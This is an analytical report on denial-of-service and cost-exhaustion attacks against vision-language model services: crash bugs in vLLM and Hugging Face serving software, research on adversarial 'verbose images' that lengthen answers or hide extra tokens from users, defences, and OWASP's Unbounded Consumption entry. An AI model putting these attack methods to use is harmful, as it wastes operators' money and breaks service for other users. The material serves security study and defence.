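The first flaw was in Hugging Face's serving software, which fetched images from the web without limiting how much it downloaded. This could use up the server's network capacity, memory and CPU time. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-0599 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, this happened even if the server later rejected the request for exceeding the token limit. OSV's *CVE-2026-0599* (2026) gives the severity score, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-0599* lists versions before 3.3.7 as affected.

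The second flaw was in how vLLM handles video. By default, vLLM takes at most 32 frames from a video, but one way of submitting frames bypassed this limit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) explains that a single request could make the server decompress so many frames that it ran out of memory. NixOS's *vLLM Affected by Denial of Service via Unbounded Frame Count* rates the flaw at 6.5. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) appears to describe the same flaw but rates it at 7.5, on the assumption that an attacker needs no account.

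OSV's *PYSEC-2026-143* (2026) describes the third flaw, in which a malformed image containing hardly any data could cause an error that vLLM did not handle, ending the whole server process. The flaw affected only servers running models with the Idefics3 vision component. Commercial products built on vLLM can inherit such bugs, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773* lists the company's AI Inference Server as affected.

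The scheduler can make a long answer wait, evict it or stop it at the output cap while other requests continue. But a crash ends the server process, so every user's request on it fails and every KV cache is lost, even when an answer was nearly complete. All of them must start again once the server has restarted and reloaded the model. If the application automatically resends the failed request to another server, the same image can crash that one too.

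In another vLLM flaw, a text prompt containing markers for missing images could stop one of the server's worker processes. According to Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders*, capacity in some deployments stayed reduced until someone restarted the worker by hand. NixOS lists versions from 0.6.1 as affected and 0.20.0 as the first fixed version.

Whoever operates the server bears the cost of the outage and has to install the update. A developer who runs an open model on rented GPUs keeps paying for them while they do no useful work. A hosting company loses sales, and its customers' applications stop working until it fixes the problem. The attacker may pay almost nothing, since a single request can be enough to crash the server and some providers do not charge for failed requests.

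## What verbose images have been shown to do

Verbose images do not depend on a bug. In published experiments, their effect on answer length ranges from no increase to more than a hundredfold increase. Much of this variation comes from how much access the attacker has to the model. Much of the rest comes from test design, because the output cap and the normal answer length together limit the possible increase.

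### With full access to the model

Gao and colleagues tested their white-box method on four open models, using 1,000 pictures from each of MS-COCO and ImageNet, two collections of photographs that researchers often use for testing. Each colour value in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8. After altering a picture in 1,000 steps, they had the model caption it with an output cap of 512 tokens. These are the average lengths on MS-COCO:

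| Model | Original picture | Altered picture | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 tokens | 319 tokens | 32 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 tokens | 227 tokens | 26 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 tokens | 140 tokens | 2.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 tokens | 321 tokens | 7.1 |

The headline figures, 7.87 times on MS-COCO and 8.56 times on ImageNet, compare average output lengths across all four models. BLIP and BLIP-2 normally write captions of about ten tokens, so a few hundred extra tokens make their captions many times longer. InstructBLIP's captions only about doubled. Gu and colleagues point out that the delay varied in the same way, from roughly 2 times normal on InstructBLIP to 24 times on BLIP. At $10 per million tokens, BLIP's extra 309 tokens would cost about a third of a cent.

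The altered pictures tended to produce either long or short answers, with few in between. Some of the short answers were ordinary captions, because the attack had failed. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 also produced some short refusals to describe the picture.

The long answers made little sense. In BLIP's captions for the altered photographs, 80% of the objects mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 11% for the originals. The caption for one altered photograph of a cat in front of a television mentioned bears, laptops and pizzas. Anyone who read such captions would notice that something was wrong, but if an application stores captions without showing them to anyone, its developer might not find out for a long time.

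### How the output cap sets the multiple

Gao and colleagues repeated the BLIP-2 test with four different caps. The normal captions stayed at about 8 tokens throughout.

| Output cap | Average altered caption on MS-COCO | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 62 tokens | 8 |
| 256 | 109 tokens | 13 |
| 512 | 227 tokens | 26 |
| 1,024 | 418 tokens | 51 |

The average answer length stayed between 41% and 48% of the cap. That is roughly what would happen if a little under half of the answers reached the cap and the others stayed short. Doubling the cap therefore doubles the multiple, even though the attack is no better at keeping the model from stopping.

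*An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack. It first searches for a text that makes the language model write for as long as possible, then alters a picture until the vision encoder turns it into numbers resembling those for that text. The attack requires the weights of the vision encoder and of the network that connects it to the language model, but not the language model's weights. The search also places the text's numbers directly where the picture's would go, which a customer of an ordinary hosted service cannot do.

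Luo and colleagues tested 100 MS-COCO images on four open models with a cap of 1,024 output tokens. Every answer reached the cap on three of the models, and nearly every answer did on the fourth. The reported increases in output length range from 6.48 times for Qwen2-VL to 121.90 times for BLIP-2. The attack worked equally well on both models, and the multiples differ only because Qwen2-VL normally writes 158 tokens and BLIP-2 writes 8.

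Luo and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' method. On InstructBLIP, it raised the average output length from 12 tokens to 1,004, or 86 times, whereas Gao and colleagues had measured 2.2 times on a model of the same name. Luo and colleagues used 5,000 steps instead of 1,000, a higher cap on output length and a different prompt. They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token instead of picking at random among likely ones. The increase measured in one set-up is therefore a poor predictor of the increase in another.

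Newer open models normally write longer answers, so verbose images lengthen them by a smaller factor. In Luo and colleagues' tests, verbose images lengthened answers by a factor of 4.8 on LLaVA-1.5 and 5.1 on Qwen2-VL. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports increases by a factor of 2.7 on LLaVA-NeXT and 3.1 on Qwen2.5-VL, using random sampling and a cap of 512 tokens.

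An attacker with full access to a model of this kind can reasonably expect an increase of three to five times if the output cap is moderate. Such access is less rare than it sounds, because anyone can download an open model. An attacker who learns which one an application uses can prepare images on an identical copy. The white-box results are therefore a serious concern for developers who run a popular open model without modifying it, but they are much less relevant to a commercial model whose weights are secret.

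Gu and colleagues extended the idea to video with VidDoS, which uses a single patch that the attacker prepares once and can then add to any video. On three video models, it increased the number of output tokens more than 205-fold and the delay more than 15-fold. The delay probably grew less because it includes the time a model needs to process a video before it writes anything, which a longer answer does not change.

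### Answers that the user cannot see

Verbose answers look strange, so in *Hidden Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to hide the extra output. Their images lead the model to answer the question normally and then repeat a special token instead of stopping. Special tokens mark structure, such as the start of a message, and serving software usually removes them before showing the answer. The user sees an ordinary reply that takes a long time to finish.

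The attacker in this scenario posts images online and does not know what users will ask about them. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated 60 questions for each picture, used 40 of them to make the altered version and tested it on the other 20. The output cap was 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Normal answer | Altered: all tokens | Altered: visible tokens | Answers reaching the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
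| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80 | 1,543 | 160 | 72% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 324 | 1,831 | 468 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 212 | 1,495 | 298 | 68% |

The largest increase, 19.2 times on Qwen2.5-VL, was again on the model with the shortest normal answers. A grading model rated the visible part of Qwen2.5-VL's answers as highly as normal ones, though its ratings for the other two models fell somewhat. Answers to ordinary verbose images were rated much lower, averaging 1.59 out of 5 on Gemma 3, compared with 4.09 for normal answers.

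However, the test used only ten pictures and allowed much larger alterations than Gao and colleagues did, with a limit of 64 instead of 8. The researchers altered each picture after the model's own preprocessing, and found the changes inconspicuous when they converted it back. With a limit of 8, almost no answer reached the cap, and the increase fell to between 1.4 and 2 times. Random sampling also weakened the attack on Qwen2.5-VL, reducing the share of answers that reached the cap from 72% to 45%, but it made little difference on Gemma 3.

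Zhang and colleagues measured computing time and did not test whether a provider would bill for the invisible tokens. A provider that counts tokens as the model generates them probably would, since providers already charge for hidden reasoning. At $10 per million tokens, an average altered answer from Qwen2.5-VL would then cost 1.5 cents, including 0.16 cents for the visible text. The developer could discover the problem by comparing the billed token count with the length of the text, but could not read the invisible tokens to find the cause. If the provider instead counts tokens after removing the special ones, the developer pays for the visible text and the provider bears the cost of the rest.

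A provider can also simply stop the model from generating the token that opens a new message, or end the answer when that token appears, because an ordinary answer never needs it. Tokens that mark the position of an object in a picture are harder to block because some applications need them. Zhang and colleagues found that these tokens worked at least as well for the attack as the message-opening token.

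### Images made for a different model

An attacker who lacks a commercial model's weights can make a verbose image using an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one. Researchers call this transfer, and their results on whether it works conflict.

Gao and colleagues tested images made for each of their four models on the other three. On MiniGPT-4, images made for the other models raised the average MS-COCO answer from 45 tokens to between 229 and 297, nearly as high as images made for MiniGPT-4 did. InstructBLIP's answers grew from 64 tokens to between 92 and 109, and BLIP-2's from 9 to between 36 and 141. BLIP's answers grew only from 10 tokens to 15 on images made for BLIP-2.

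Two further results for BLIP, of 63 and 49 tokens, probably came from the wrong models. BLIP generates about 60 tokens a second elsewhere in the paper, but it reportedly took 10 seconds to write the 49 tokens, which matches MiniGPT-4's speed. The timing of the 63-token result matches InstructBLIP.

The remaining results do show transfer, but between closely related models. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use the Vicuna-7B language model and build on BLIP-2's way of processing images. An attacker targeting a commercial model rarely has such a similar model to practise on.

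Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, found almost no transfer when they tested Gao and colleagues' method on models for which the images had not been made. On MS-COCO, the average answer length fell by 2.93% on Flamingo and 6.98% on BLIP. Compressing the pictures as JPEG files, with no attack, lengthened BLIP's captions by 28.86%. On the newer LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the transferred images lengthened answers by 1.41% and 2.59%.

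The images used in this test may have been weak. When Wang and colleagues ran the same method with full access, they used 50 steps instead of 1,000, and BLIP's captions grew by 125% instead of 32-fold. If they made the transferred images the same way, that could help explain why they found an increase of only 3.95% on MiniGPT-4, where Gao and colleagues had found at least a fivefold increase.

Zhang and colleagues optimized their Hidden Tail images for 5,000 steps on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, but the images did not transfer well to five other models, including a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL. None of the five models gave an answer that reached the cap. MiMo-VL's answers averaged 331 tokens, compared with 324 normally, while Gemma 3's grew by about a third. Hidden Tail may transfer worse than an image that simply provokes more text, because it depends on special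 tokens, which each model handles differently.

Ni and colleagues ran the most useful transfer test for a commercial service. Their attack, Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization (JPPO), alters the image and builds a prompt of up to 200 words, so it gives the attacker more control than a verbose image alone. Attacks transferred between five open models made answers 5.15 times as long on average. The researchers then sent 500 attacks to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 500 to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, each paired with a normal request. The median answer was 1.07 times as long on Gemini and 1.12 times as long on Qwen. Only 18.8% of the Gemini answers and 24.2% of the Qwen answers grew by more than a fifth.

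An attacker who controls only the image would presumably do worse. JPPO also shows that success between open models is a poor guide to results on a large commercial model. On current evidence, most verbose images prepared on an open model and posted online would probably have little effect on Gemini.

### With token probabilities

Wang and colleagues designed VLMInferSlow for attackers who can send requests to a service and see both the answer and the model's probability for each possible token. In each round, the method makes ten versions of the picture with slightly different random noise and compares the answers to estimate which changes help. It favours changes that lengthen the answer, make the end-of-sequence token less likely or spread the probability more evenly over the 100 most likely tokens. The researchers ran 500 rounds per picture, which took 5,000 requests.

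On MS-COCO, answers grew by 128% on Flamingo, 76% on GIT, 72% on BLIP and 52% on Florence. Flamingo, GIT and BLIP usually produce very short captions, so even more than doubling the length adds very little to a bill. In one example, Flamingo's caption for a red telephone box went from 6 tokens to a rambling sentence of 39.

In Wang and colleagues' own test, the method lengthened Qwen2.5-VL's answers by 61%. Zhang and colleagues tried it with questions the attacker had not seen and measured increases of 2.1 times on that model, 1.5 times on MiMo-VL and 1.4 times on Gemma 3. Almost none of these answers reached the cap of 2,048 tokens, so the attack made the models wordier without stopping them from finishing.

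Access to token probabilities is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues state that most commercial providers, including OpenAI and Google, return them. That overstated the access available even in 2025, when OpenAI's API returned probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for some models, while Anthropic's returned none. A list of 20 often omits the end-of-sequence token in the middle of an answer, because its probability there is tiny.

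The attack is weaker without this information, but it still works. Guided only by the length of the answer, which any customer can measure, it lengthened Flamingo's captions by 64%, half the increase from the full method.

### With only the final answer

ChronoPatch, the attack by Xing and colleagues, relies only on the length of the model's answers. It starts with 100 versions of a picture, each with randomly coloured patches covering up to 5% of its area. The attacker submits them all, keeps those that produce the longest answers, and combines and changes them to make new ones. Once a version produces a long enough answer, the attacker gradually makes the patches less conspicuous, checking each time that the answer stays long.

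Xing and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures from each of three collections. The output cap was 512 tokens for BLIP and 1,024 for the others. On MS-COCO, the average answer grew as follows:

| Model | Original picture | Altered picture | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 23 tokens | 30 tokens | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 128 tokens | 185 tokens | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 403 tokens | 938 tokens | 2.3 |
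| InternVL3 8B | 244 tokens | 1,022 tokens | 4.2 |

The paper gives a 48% increase for BLIP, but its average lengths imply about 32%. InternVL3 reached the cap nearly every time, so a higher cap would probably have produced a larger multiple. ChronoPatch did better than Gao and colleagues' method in most of these tests, but the comparison confined the older method, which normally alters every pixel, to the same small area of the picture.

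InternVL3's long answers were mostly repetition. About 66% of their four-token sequences had already occurred in the same answer, compared with 8% in normal answers. For Qwen3-VL, the share rose from 0.4% to 30%. The experiments used greedy decoding with no control on repetition, so a model could easily get stuck in a loop. Even a random search for patches made Qwen3-VL reach the cap on 63% of pictures, compared with 96% for the full first stage of ChronoPatch.

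A repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used, shortened the attack answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. That would bring InternVL3's average down to about 345 tokens, not far above normal. The penalty also changed 94 of 100 normal answers from Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 from InternVL3, although their average length changed by only a few percent. Stopping an answer when it became repetitive was less effective, shortening attack answers by 27% on Qwen3-VL and 36% on InternVL3.

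Changing the picture before the model sees it also helped. Without any defence, the attack lengthened Qwen3-VL's answers by 111% in this test, which matches the paper's result for patches covering 3% of the picture. JPEG compression reduced the increase to 59%, blurring to 56% and using fewer colour levels to 45%. However, the tests used images made without these defences. Someone attacking a service that always compresses pictures would see the effect of compression while searching for patches, and could select ones that survive it.

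ChronoPatch was less effective on larger models. With a limit of 500 requests per picture, it reached the cap for 92% of pictures on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but only 36% on the 32-billion-parameter version. The eventual increase also fell from 183% to 110%. If this trend continues, the largest commercial models should be even harder to attack, though they differ from Qwen3-VL in more than size.

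### Tests on three commercial services

Xing and colleagues also attacked ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using at most 500 requests per service.

| Model | Increase in answer length | Increase to be expected in total time | Total time measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | At most 1.82 times | 2.25 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | At most 1.42 times | 1.82 times |
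| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | At most 1.38 times | 2.29 times |

The third column is calculated as if each token took as long as before. A request also includes work that does not grow with the answer, such as processing the picture, so its total time should rise by a smaller percentage than the answer's length. On all three services the time rose by a larger percentage, so longer answers alone do not explain the delays. The models may have done extra reasoning that was not included in the token counts, or the services may have been busier during some of the requests. The timings on the open models do not help explain the extra delay, because each request had a GPU to itself.

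The length figures also warrant caution because the paper does not state how many pictures the researchers tested on these services, what prompt they used or what output cap applied. They may have tested very few pictures if 500 requests had to cover the whole test of a service. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the search took about 800 to 1,000 requests on average to bring a single picture to the cap.

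A commercial model may answer the same request differently each time, so a search that keeps the longest answer is likely to pick up some that were long by chance. Xing and colleagues partly guarded against this by sending normal and altered pictures in random order with identical prompts and settings. But they do not report how often they repeated each pair, or whether an arbitrary coloured patch would have had a similar effect. A model that describes a strange patch in the corner of a photograph will write a longer description simply because there is more to describe.

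Ni and colleagues' larger test on the same Gemini model found a median increase of 7%, compared with ChronoPatch's 42.4%. The results are compatible because ChronoPatch adjusts each image based on the target model's answers, while JPPO's attacks were developed on other models. An attacker can probably lengthen a commercial model's answers by adjusting images based on that model's responses, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

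If they are right, the financial damage is small. Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 photographs in the earlier captioning example made Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 37.6% more than its usual 100 tokens. The shop would pay $2.82 on top of the normal output charge of $150. ChatGPT-5's increase of 81.5% would add about $6 at the same price. The example that gave an extra $67.50 assumed answers ten times as long as usual, which none of these experiments achieved on a commercial service.

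The attacker also has to reproduce the application's conditions. ChronoPatch prepares a picture for one fixed prompt, so an attacker who searches for a picture through their own account has to guess the developer's instructions. Searching through the application itself removes the need to guess, but with a quota of 50 images a day, 500 requests would take ten days. Xing and colleagues did not test whether their pictures still work with other prompts, although Zhang and colleagues did so for Hidden Tail. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that the patches may remain visible.

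### Results by level of access

The multiples below come from tests with different prompts, sampling methods and normal answer lengths, so differences between rows do not reflect attack strength alone. A multiple below 1 means the answers became shorter.

| Attack | Access needed | Models tested | Output cap (tokens) | Length compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images, original test on MS-COCO | Full | BLIP, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 | 512 | 2.2 to 32 times; 7.87 overall |
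| Verbose Images, repeated on newer models | Full | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL | 1,024 | 4.8 to 5.1 times |
| Hidden Tail, large alteration | Full | Qwen2.5-VL, MiMo-VL, Gemma 3 | 2,048 | 5.7 to 19.2 times |
| Hidden Tail, small alteration | Full | Qwen2.5-VL, MiMo-VL, Gemma 3 | 2,048 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Search for a text, then a matching image | Vision encoder and connecting network | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL | 1,024 | 6.5 to 122 times |
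| Verbose Images, transferred | Full access to another model | Flamingo, BLIP, GIT, Florence | Not stated | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| JPPO, transferred | Full access to another model, and control of the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 512 in the main tests | Median 1.07 and 1.12 times |
| VLMInferSlow | Answers and token probabilities | Flamingo, BLIP, GIT, Florence | Not stated | 1.5 to 2.3 times |
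| ChronoPatch, open models | Final answers | BLIP-Large, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 | 512 or 1,024 | 1.3 to 4.2 times |
| ChronoPatch, commercial models | Final answers, at most 500 requests per service | ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | 1.38 to 1.82 times |

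## Unbounded consumption as a listed security risk

Developers who have never heard of verbose images may still know the broader risk to which they belong. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the ten most serious security risks for various kinds of software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers applications built on large language models, first appeared in 2023. All three editions have an entry on excessive use of a model, but OWASP has changed its name, scope and rank:

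| Edition | Name of the entry | Rank | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Model Denial of Service | 4 | Requests that slow or stop a service, especially very long inputs |
| 2025 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that leads to outages, financial loss or model copying |
| 2026 | Unbounded Consumption | 6 | The same harms, with more attention to attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing |

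### From long inputs to uncontrolled use

OWASP's *LLM04*, the 2023 entry, describes an attacker who makes a model consume an exceptionally large amount of resources, which worsens the service for everyone and may lead to high bills. Four of its six examples involve filling or exceeding the context window, the maximum amount of text, input and output combined, that a model can handle at once.

Three of OWASP's seven recommendations in 2023 were to check what users send, limit its length, and restrict how many requests each user or IP address can make. None of these would stop a verbose image, which is no larger than an ordinary picture and needs only one request. OWASP also recommended capping the resources each request may use. That would help, but the entry presents the cap as a way to slow down complex requests and does not mention the length of answers.

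One of the 2023 attack scenarios is closer to a verbose image. A tool that uses a model to gather information from the web reads a page whose text makes it request many more pages. The user's question is harmless, and the attacker has only posted the text online.

OWASP published the 2025 edition in November 2024. It replaced Model Denial of Service with Unbounded Consumption, now listed tenth, as Sauter notes in *Beyond DoS*. The new entry first describes Unbounded Consumption as the process in which a model generates outputs from inputs, which is too broad because it would cover every use of a model. Under the working definition in the next paragraph, an application has this fault if it allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model on an input. OWASP lists the results as denial of service, economic loss, model theft and degraded service.

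Model theft had its own entry in 2023, which covered attackers who gain unauthorized access to a model and take it. The 2025 entry covers copying through queries, in which an attacker collects many answers and uses them to train another model to behave the same way. If an application doesn't limit use, attackers can more easily copy the model or run up a huge bill, so OWASP treats both as results of the same fault.

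The harms are different, however. If a competitor sends a million questions to a service that charges by the token and pays in full, the provider earns money from every answer. But the provider may lose far more than it earns if the competitor ends up with a good copy of the model.

None of the 15 countermeasures in OWASP's 2025 entry caps output tokens or spending. The recommended quotas restrict only the number of requests. Timeouts and per-request resource limits would do more against a verbose image.

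OWASP also advises services to reveal as little as possible about token probabilities, probably because they are useful for copying a model. Limiting this information would also make VLMInferSlow less effective, since it relies on those probabilities.

The 2025 entry does not mention images. Its reading list includes a paper on sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. Verbose images apply that idea to vision-language models.

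### Who "the provider" is

OWASP warns in its 2025 entry that denial of wallet places "unsustainable financial burdens on the provider". An attack scenario in the same entry puts the costs on "the service provider", and the 2023 entry puts them on "the host". All three terms refer to the same company if it runs its own model for its own application, but they are ambiguous when a developer rents the model from somebody else.

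OWASP explains that the attacker exploits the pay-per-use pricing of cloud AI services. The developer pays these charges, so "the provider" must mean whoever provides the application to end users. The company that runs the model normally earns money from the extra tokens, except on free tiers and flat subscriptions.

A developer who misreads the phrase might leave the problem to OpenAI or Google, whose spending limits can be hundreds of times a small customer's normal bill. The countermeasures are similarly ambiguous because OWASP does not sort them by who can apply them. A developer who rents a model can check uploads, set a quota for each end user and keep logs. Only the company that controls the model can train it to resist hostile inputs, but that company often cannot tell the application's end users apart.

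### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP (2026) gives August 3, 2026 as the date of the third edition of its LLM Top 10. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, the largest climb on the list.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for this one OWASP also used incident records. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to influence the ranking. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. It then used classifiers to sort the records, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to categorize.

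The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter:

overall score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incident data

A risk that scored 40 out of 100 in the vote and 80 in the incident data would score 50 overall. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they consider the list a consensus product and did not want one unusual year of data to override that consensus.

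The vote and the data disagreed most about two other risks. Prompt injection, in which someone's input makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend, came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data, and ended up two places higher than in 2025.

OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, argues that the low public count for prompt injection understates the risk because good defences keep successful attacks out of the public record. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom succeeded for other reasons, or seldom tried. The same uncertainty applies to verbose images, where a lack of recorded cases could mean either that nobody uses them or that nobody has noticed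 their use.

Unbounded Consumption seems to have risen because of the vote. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise to "practitioner weighting", at a time when companies could see the cost of excessive use on their invoices. The new rank is therefore better evidence of practitioners' worry about runaway costs than of an increase in attacks. Mend.io and Citadelo both sell AI security services, so they have a reason to stress the dangers, but no obvious reason to credit the vote over the incident data.

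Ranks are also relative, so an entry can rise without becoming more dangerous. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling was no safer than before and fell from fifth place to tenth because the risks above it had become more urgent.

Because OWASP drew on vulnerability databases, its data could include many flaws that nobody has exploited and miss many cases of ordinary overuse. These databases record software flaws, such as the one that let a malformed image crash vLLM, whether or not anyone has used them in an attack. A developer whose bill triples because an application has no quota may have no such flaw to report, and may prefer not to disclose the overuse.

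### Cost asymmetry

The 2026 entry puts less emphasis on denial of service and more on cost asymmetry. As quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP warns that attackers can "trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". They might use a specially written prompt, stolen credentials or a manipulated workflow. Invicti says that lengthy reasoning, multimodal requests and tools the model can call multiply the cost of a single input.

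The entry covers pictures because it refers to multimodal requests, but neither Invicti nor Citadelo mentions pictures altered to lengthen an answer. An ordinary 4K photograph also fits the description, and the attacker doesn't have to prepare it.

Preparing a verbose image costs the attacker money. Suppose they use ChronoPatch, which needs only the model's answers, and send 500 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their own account. If each request has 1,000 input tokens and produces an answer of about 100 tokens, the search costs $2.25. The finished image might lengthen a 100-token caption by 37.6%, the increase measured on that model. Each use would then cost the victim an extra 0.056 cents, so the victim would have to process the image about 4,000 times to lose as much as the attacker spent.

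The attacker could run the search through the victim's application so that the developer pays for it. But the 500 requests would cost the developer as much as 4,000 uses of the finished picture, and sending 500 ordinary photographs would cost about the same as the search. The attacker could avoid the commercial service's charges by preparing the image on a downloaded open model, but images made that way have had little effect on large commercial models. On current evidence, verbose images are a poor example of the asymmetry that OWASP describes, unless the victim runs a vulnerable open model or processes the same picture many times.

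OWASP's new advice covers what the 2025 countermeasures left out. According to Invicti, OWASP no longer considers request limits sufficient and calls for token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it consumes too much. Citadelo adds that these breakers should limit loops and recursion depth (how many layers of further calls one call can trigger). Infosecurity Magazine's summary still includes request quotas, so OWASP seems to have kept the old limits and added new ones. Token and spending limits would curb the consumption caused by a verbose image even if the developer never learned why the answers were long.

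Agents make request limits even less reliable. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, including retries of failed steps. If an application allows each user 50 requests a day and each request triggers 100 model calls, one user can trigger 5,000 calls a day. Cohen recommends a budget for each user and session, and limits on steps and tool calls.

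Since December 2025, OWASP has had a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act through tools and keep information between sessions. The 2026 entry on Unbounded Consumption refers readers to it. An agent that fetches a verbose image while browsing would be relevant to both lists.

### MITRE, NIST and CWE

An appendix to the 2026 edition matches OWASP's ten risks to nine other frameworks. The frameworks are awkward to compare because some classify attackers' techniques, some software flaws, and others ways for an organization to manage risk.

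MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS separates Denial of AI Service, which aims to slow or stop a service, from Cost Harvesting, which aims to make it more expensive to run. This matches the distinction between denial of service and denial of wallet more closely than OWASP's single entry does. A verbose image could belong to either category, depending on whether it mainly delays other users or raises the bill. A hard spending cap can also turn Cost Harvesting into Denial of AI Service.

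The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goal. Its taxonomy lists energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume more energy and take longer, as attacks on availability. This category is the closest match to a verbose image, and Gao and colleagues used the same term in their paper's title. But it covers wasted computation regardless of who pays for it. OWASP's appendix uses two other NIST documents, on managing AI risk, but not this taxonomy.

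MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws. CWE-400 covers uncontrolled resource consumption, and CWE-770 covers the allocation of resources without limits. CWE-405 covers products in which an adversary can cause excessive consumption without doing equivalent work or proving that they have permission. This closely resembles OWASP's cost asymmetry, but the entry also applies to software without AI.

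OWASP's list of API risks includes the same fault under the name Unrestricted Resource Consumption. The research organization RAND recommends a single control against both that risk and Model Denial of Service, which is automatically detecting and blocking suspicious traffic. This would probably catch a flood of requests more easily than a few image requests that produce long answers.

| Classification | What it sorts | Relevant category | How a verbose image fits |
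|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risks in applications | Unbounded Consumption | One possible cause of excessive use |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting | Either, depending on the harm |
| NIST taxonomy | Attacks on machine learning | Energy-latency attacks | An input that wastes computation |
| CWE | Flaws in software | CWE-400, CWE-405, CWE-770 | A way to exploit a missing limit |

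None of these categories is specific to images altered to lengthen an answer.

### One category or several

A broad category suits a developer who is deciding which limits to build. The developer often cannot tell at first whether a verbose image, a stolen key or a faulty agent has caused a sudden rise in use, and a spending cap limits the loss in all three cases. Cohen similarly notes that an attack on an agent and an accidental loop can both exhaust the budget and slow the service for everyone else. A category defined by the missing limit also covers techniques that nobody has invented yet, so OWASP does not have to add an entry for each one.

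One objection to the Unbounded Consumption category is that it mixes attacks, theft and overspending, which need different responses once the developer knows the cause. The developer should cancel a stolen key, repair a faulty agent and block a hostile end user. If the cause is a verbose image on a third-party website, the developer should block the image rather than the user.

Model copying fits least well under unbounded consumption, because a patient attacker can spread the queries over many paid accounts that each stay within their limits. The 2025 entry also includes attacks that extract a model's weights through a side channel (information that a system leaks unintentionally), and these attacks need not involve heavy use. *Input threats*, from the separate OWASP AI Exchange project, lists "AI Resource exhaustion" and "Model exfiltration" as different threats.

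The broad category is reasonable for choosing defences, because most of the limits are worth having whatever the cause. It is much less useful for estimating how often attacks happen. Practitioners' votes support the view that uncontrolled use is a common design fault, but they are not evidence that attackers use verbose images or any other particular technique. Even a large number of incidents in this category would not show how common attacks are, because some could be deliberate attacks and others could be agents caught in a loop. OWASP could make the data more useful by counting incidents separately by whether an attacker was involved and, if so, how they caused the excess use.

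## How verbose images compare with the ways services lose money

Individual cases show more clearly than OWASP's ranking how attackers cause excess use. In 2026, victims and journalists described losses of $5,000 to about $1 million. Most of the attackers had stolen a credential, some had abused free trials, and none needed an altered image.

### Stolen keys

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials, often API keys, to run AI models at the victim's expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the practice to May 2024 and has since found an underground market for stolen access.

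Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's security business. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as reporting fraudulent charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" and totals of up to $1 million before victims cut off access.

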